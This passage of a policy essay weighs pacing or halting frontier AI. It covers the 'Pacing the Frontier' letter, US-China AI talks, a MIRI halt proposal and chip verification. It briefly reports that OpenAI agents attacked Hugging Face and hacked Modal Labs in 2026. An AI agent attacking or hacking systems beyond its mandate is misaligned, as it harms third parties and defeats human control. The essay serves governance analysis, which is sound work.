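If waiting is not an option, centralization is the better choice. Waiting is better still if people can freely choose either order afterward. But if waiting requires central control, waiting is better than permanent centralization only when r is above 0.5. In this example, a temporary authority that is unlikely to step down is therefore worse than a permanent one, because the delay harms society and society rarely gets to use what it learns.

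Waiting under pluralism has the opposite problem, because if offense wins, the world has to establish central control after strong models have spread. If the probability of success is k, waiting is worth 40 + 30k, which is better than immediate centralization only when k is above two thirds. If thousands of hard drives hold copies of a dangerous model, k could be close to zero.

The example also assumes that waiting reveals the right answer. If people remain free to choose either order but their evidence about the balance is sometimes wrong, that evidence has to be right more than 80% of the time for waiting to beat immediate centralization. A delay is therefore worth much less if nobody uses it to run better experiments, such as repeating the laboratory trial on biological misuse with current models.

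### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The best-known attempt to create the option of waiting came from inside the AI companies, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, during the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterward that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

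A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

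The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, argues that this was why so many people could sign it. Someone who thinks a slowdown is urgent and someone who doubts it will ever be necessary can both want the ability to carry one out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

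In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are weak evidence of what most employees think, since many may never have seen it. The number of senior signers is more informative because they know the most about unreleased models and have a lot of money at stake in continued progress.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter too soft. He objected to the idea that the extra time could be used for security measures and oversight, which he thinks would be useless once AI was improving itself in earnest. Other critics saw the letter as the start of an international tyranny. Both complaints are hard to answer because the letter doesn't specify the tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development, and any tool that works would have to give some people the power to stop others.

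In the example's terms, the signers wanted to make waiting possible without yet accepting all its downsides. That seems sensible if the tools take years to build and could be needed within months. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments had already discussed safeguards to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models at their Beijing summit in May. Bessent said that keeping America's lead was of the utmost importance and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

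Before the next round, in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to discuss a slowdown. However, Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the Trump administration had flatly rejected calls to pace AI, while China's Foreign Ministry criticized American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

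At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council used "AI".

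The warning channel could be useful in an incident like the one in July. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But the two governments have not disclosed which incidents would require a warning (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of November 17, they also had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

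A government also has reasons to stay silent, because a warning would reveal what its models can do and how badly its labs control them. A rival might treat that information as grounds for sabotage. MAIM's supporters want much more transparency than this channel provides, and neither government seems likely to offer that without some promise about how the other would respond.

At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a ban on autonomous AI in major military actions. The principle is worthwhile, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely pressed a button when prompted by the software. The agreement also covers only military uses of AI, so both countries remain free to build stronger systems.

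Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

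### Bessent's objection

Bessent is the main American negotiator on AI and a prominent opponent of pacing. In an October interview described in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), he said that the United States must not lose its lead to China, whose models he called 80 or 90% as powerful as American ones but without guardrails. He thought the labs were responsible for managing AI's risks. When the interviewer said that AI executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

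His reply has some force. Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for a law, and a company that considers its own product dangerous shouldn't need the government's permission to stop. But the reply doesn't address the letter's concern, which was what happens when one company slows and the others don't. An analysis from Fudan University explains that Anthropic's own proposal for a pause depends on leading labs in several countries stopping together, with effective verification, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Bessent's two positions also conflict, since a voluntary American slowdown would shrink the lead he wants to protect.

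His remark in May is a better argument. China may be more willing to negotiate with a country that is ahead, much as Anthropic argued. But a lead helps in bargaining only if the country holding it is willing to trade something for an agreement. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent's November plans for the dialogue included sharing methods for testing models before release but no commitment to slow development. Garekar (2026) judges in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

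### A proposal to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI think all of this is far too little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they call for a worldwide halt until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

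They in effect reject all four doctrines. In their view, a coalition that races ahead while slowing its opponents still builds something nobody can control, and so does a government project, whether one country runs it or many. Better defenses help, but the group thinks it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one catastrophic technology too hard to defend against. The halt they propose would also come well before the recursion that is a red line under MAIM.

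The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council, which could expand to include other powerful states. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would prevent anyone from training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

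Limiting computing power wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms reduce how much of it developers need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They would therefore ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they aren't excited about it.

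Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members might eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The plan rejects the doctrines' goals but borrows several of their tools. Disrupting a project as a last resort closely resembles MAIM, except that most of the world would be on the same side.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up useful AI, America would lose its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and the system would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to agree to it.

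Supporters of the agreement respond to the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. But someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would see the agreement as imposing inspectors and research bans right away to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

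The plan may also need to be stricter now than when it was written. It called for a halt before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of certain research tasks unaided. If a halt began now, governments might therefore have to police the use of models that companies already have.

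### How far inspectors could check

Verification is easiest for large numbers of chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized, expensive chips, which few companies can make. Under the plan, governments would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones through sales records, electricity use, spying and informants, and then monitor how their owners used them. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

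If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to make small hidden clusters fairly harmless. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, the rumored pace that Davidson mentions, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a week two years from now. At the slower, threefold rate, this would take a little over four years to become possible. The limit on chips therefore stays useful only if the ban on research works.

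Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough either. Suppose the world has ten million of them and inspectors locate 99%. The missing 100,000 could do 10^24 operations in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues therefore insist that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total. A hidden data center with all 100,000 chips would use a lot of electricity and might be easy to spot, but a cheater could spread them across many smaller sites.

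Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant features for reporting a chip's activity are at an early stage, and an owner might not install the update they require. Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and they think it helps that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. This will help less as AI does more of the research.

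Export controls also make verification harder over time. The plan depends on a few factories making nearly all advanced chips, and the controls give China a strong reason to build its own factories. An agreement ten years from now might need to cover two complete supply chains, one of them built to withstand foreign pressure.

### Whether pacing favors one order

Pacing leaves the choice between centralized and pluralistic orders for later, but it isn't necessarily neutral between them, because somebody has to enforce it. The smaller a dangerous project can be, the more power enforcement takes. Inspectors can visit a limited number of buildings if such a project needs thousands of chips, but if ordinary computers become enough, enforcement starts to resemble Bostrom's surveillance of everyone. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong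 to try.

Among states, a slowdown's effect on the gap between countries depends on its rules. Suppose America is eight months ahead. If both countries stop completely, it keeps that lead. If a speed limit applies only at the frontier, so that American labs move at half their old pace while Chinese labs continue at full speed, China catches up in 16 months. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argue that Americans who want to slow down and those who want to race share the goal of containing China. A proposal that froze the current ranking would give these experts good reason to believe that, and one that let China catch up would lose much of its support in Washington.

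Within a country, pacing gives the government more power over companies and researchers. But an official who can stop a training run gains much less power than one who commands a merged national project, because the ability to stop an AI can't be used to spy on anyone or fight a war. The danger is selective enforcement, since a government could halt a critic's lab and overlook violations by a friendly one. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that easy to imagine. Buterin's all-or-nothing chip lock would prevent this, although a lock that stops everyone is harder to use for a small problem.

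The rules for ending the controls matter as much as the rules for starting them. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt after conditions such as years of success in alignment research, but somebody has to judge whether those conditions have been met. Alternatively, the controls could expire unless several governments all vote to renew them. Suppose defense has won, and each government still has an 80% chance of voting to keep its power. If one government decides, the chance that the controls expire, r, is only 0.2. If five decide independently, the chance that all of them renew is about 33%, so r rises to 0.67.

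The same rule could end the controls too early. If offense has the advantage and each of the five governments is 95% likely to recognize this and vote to renew, there is still a 23% chance that at least one refuses and the controls lapse, which leads to the worst outcome of pluralism. Waiting is then worth about 57 in the example, less than the 60 from permanent centralization. If each government is 99% likely to recognize the danger, waiting is worth about 62. An expiry rule can make temporary control worth accepting, but only if the governments can tell very reliably whether the danger is real.
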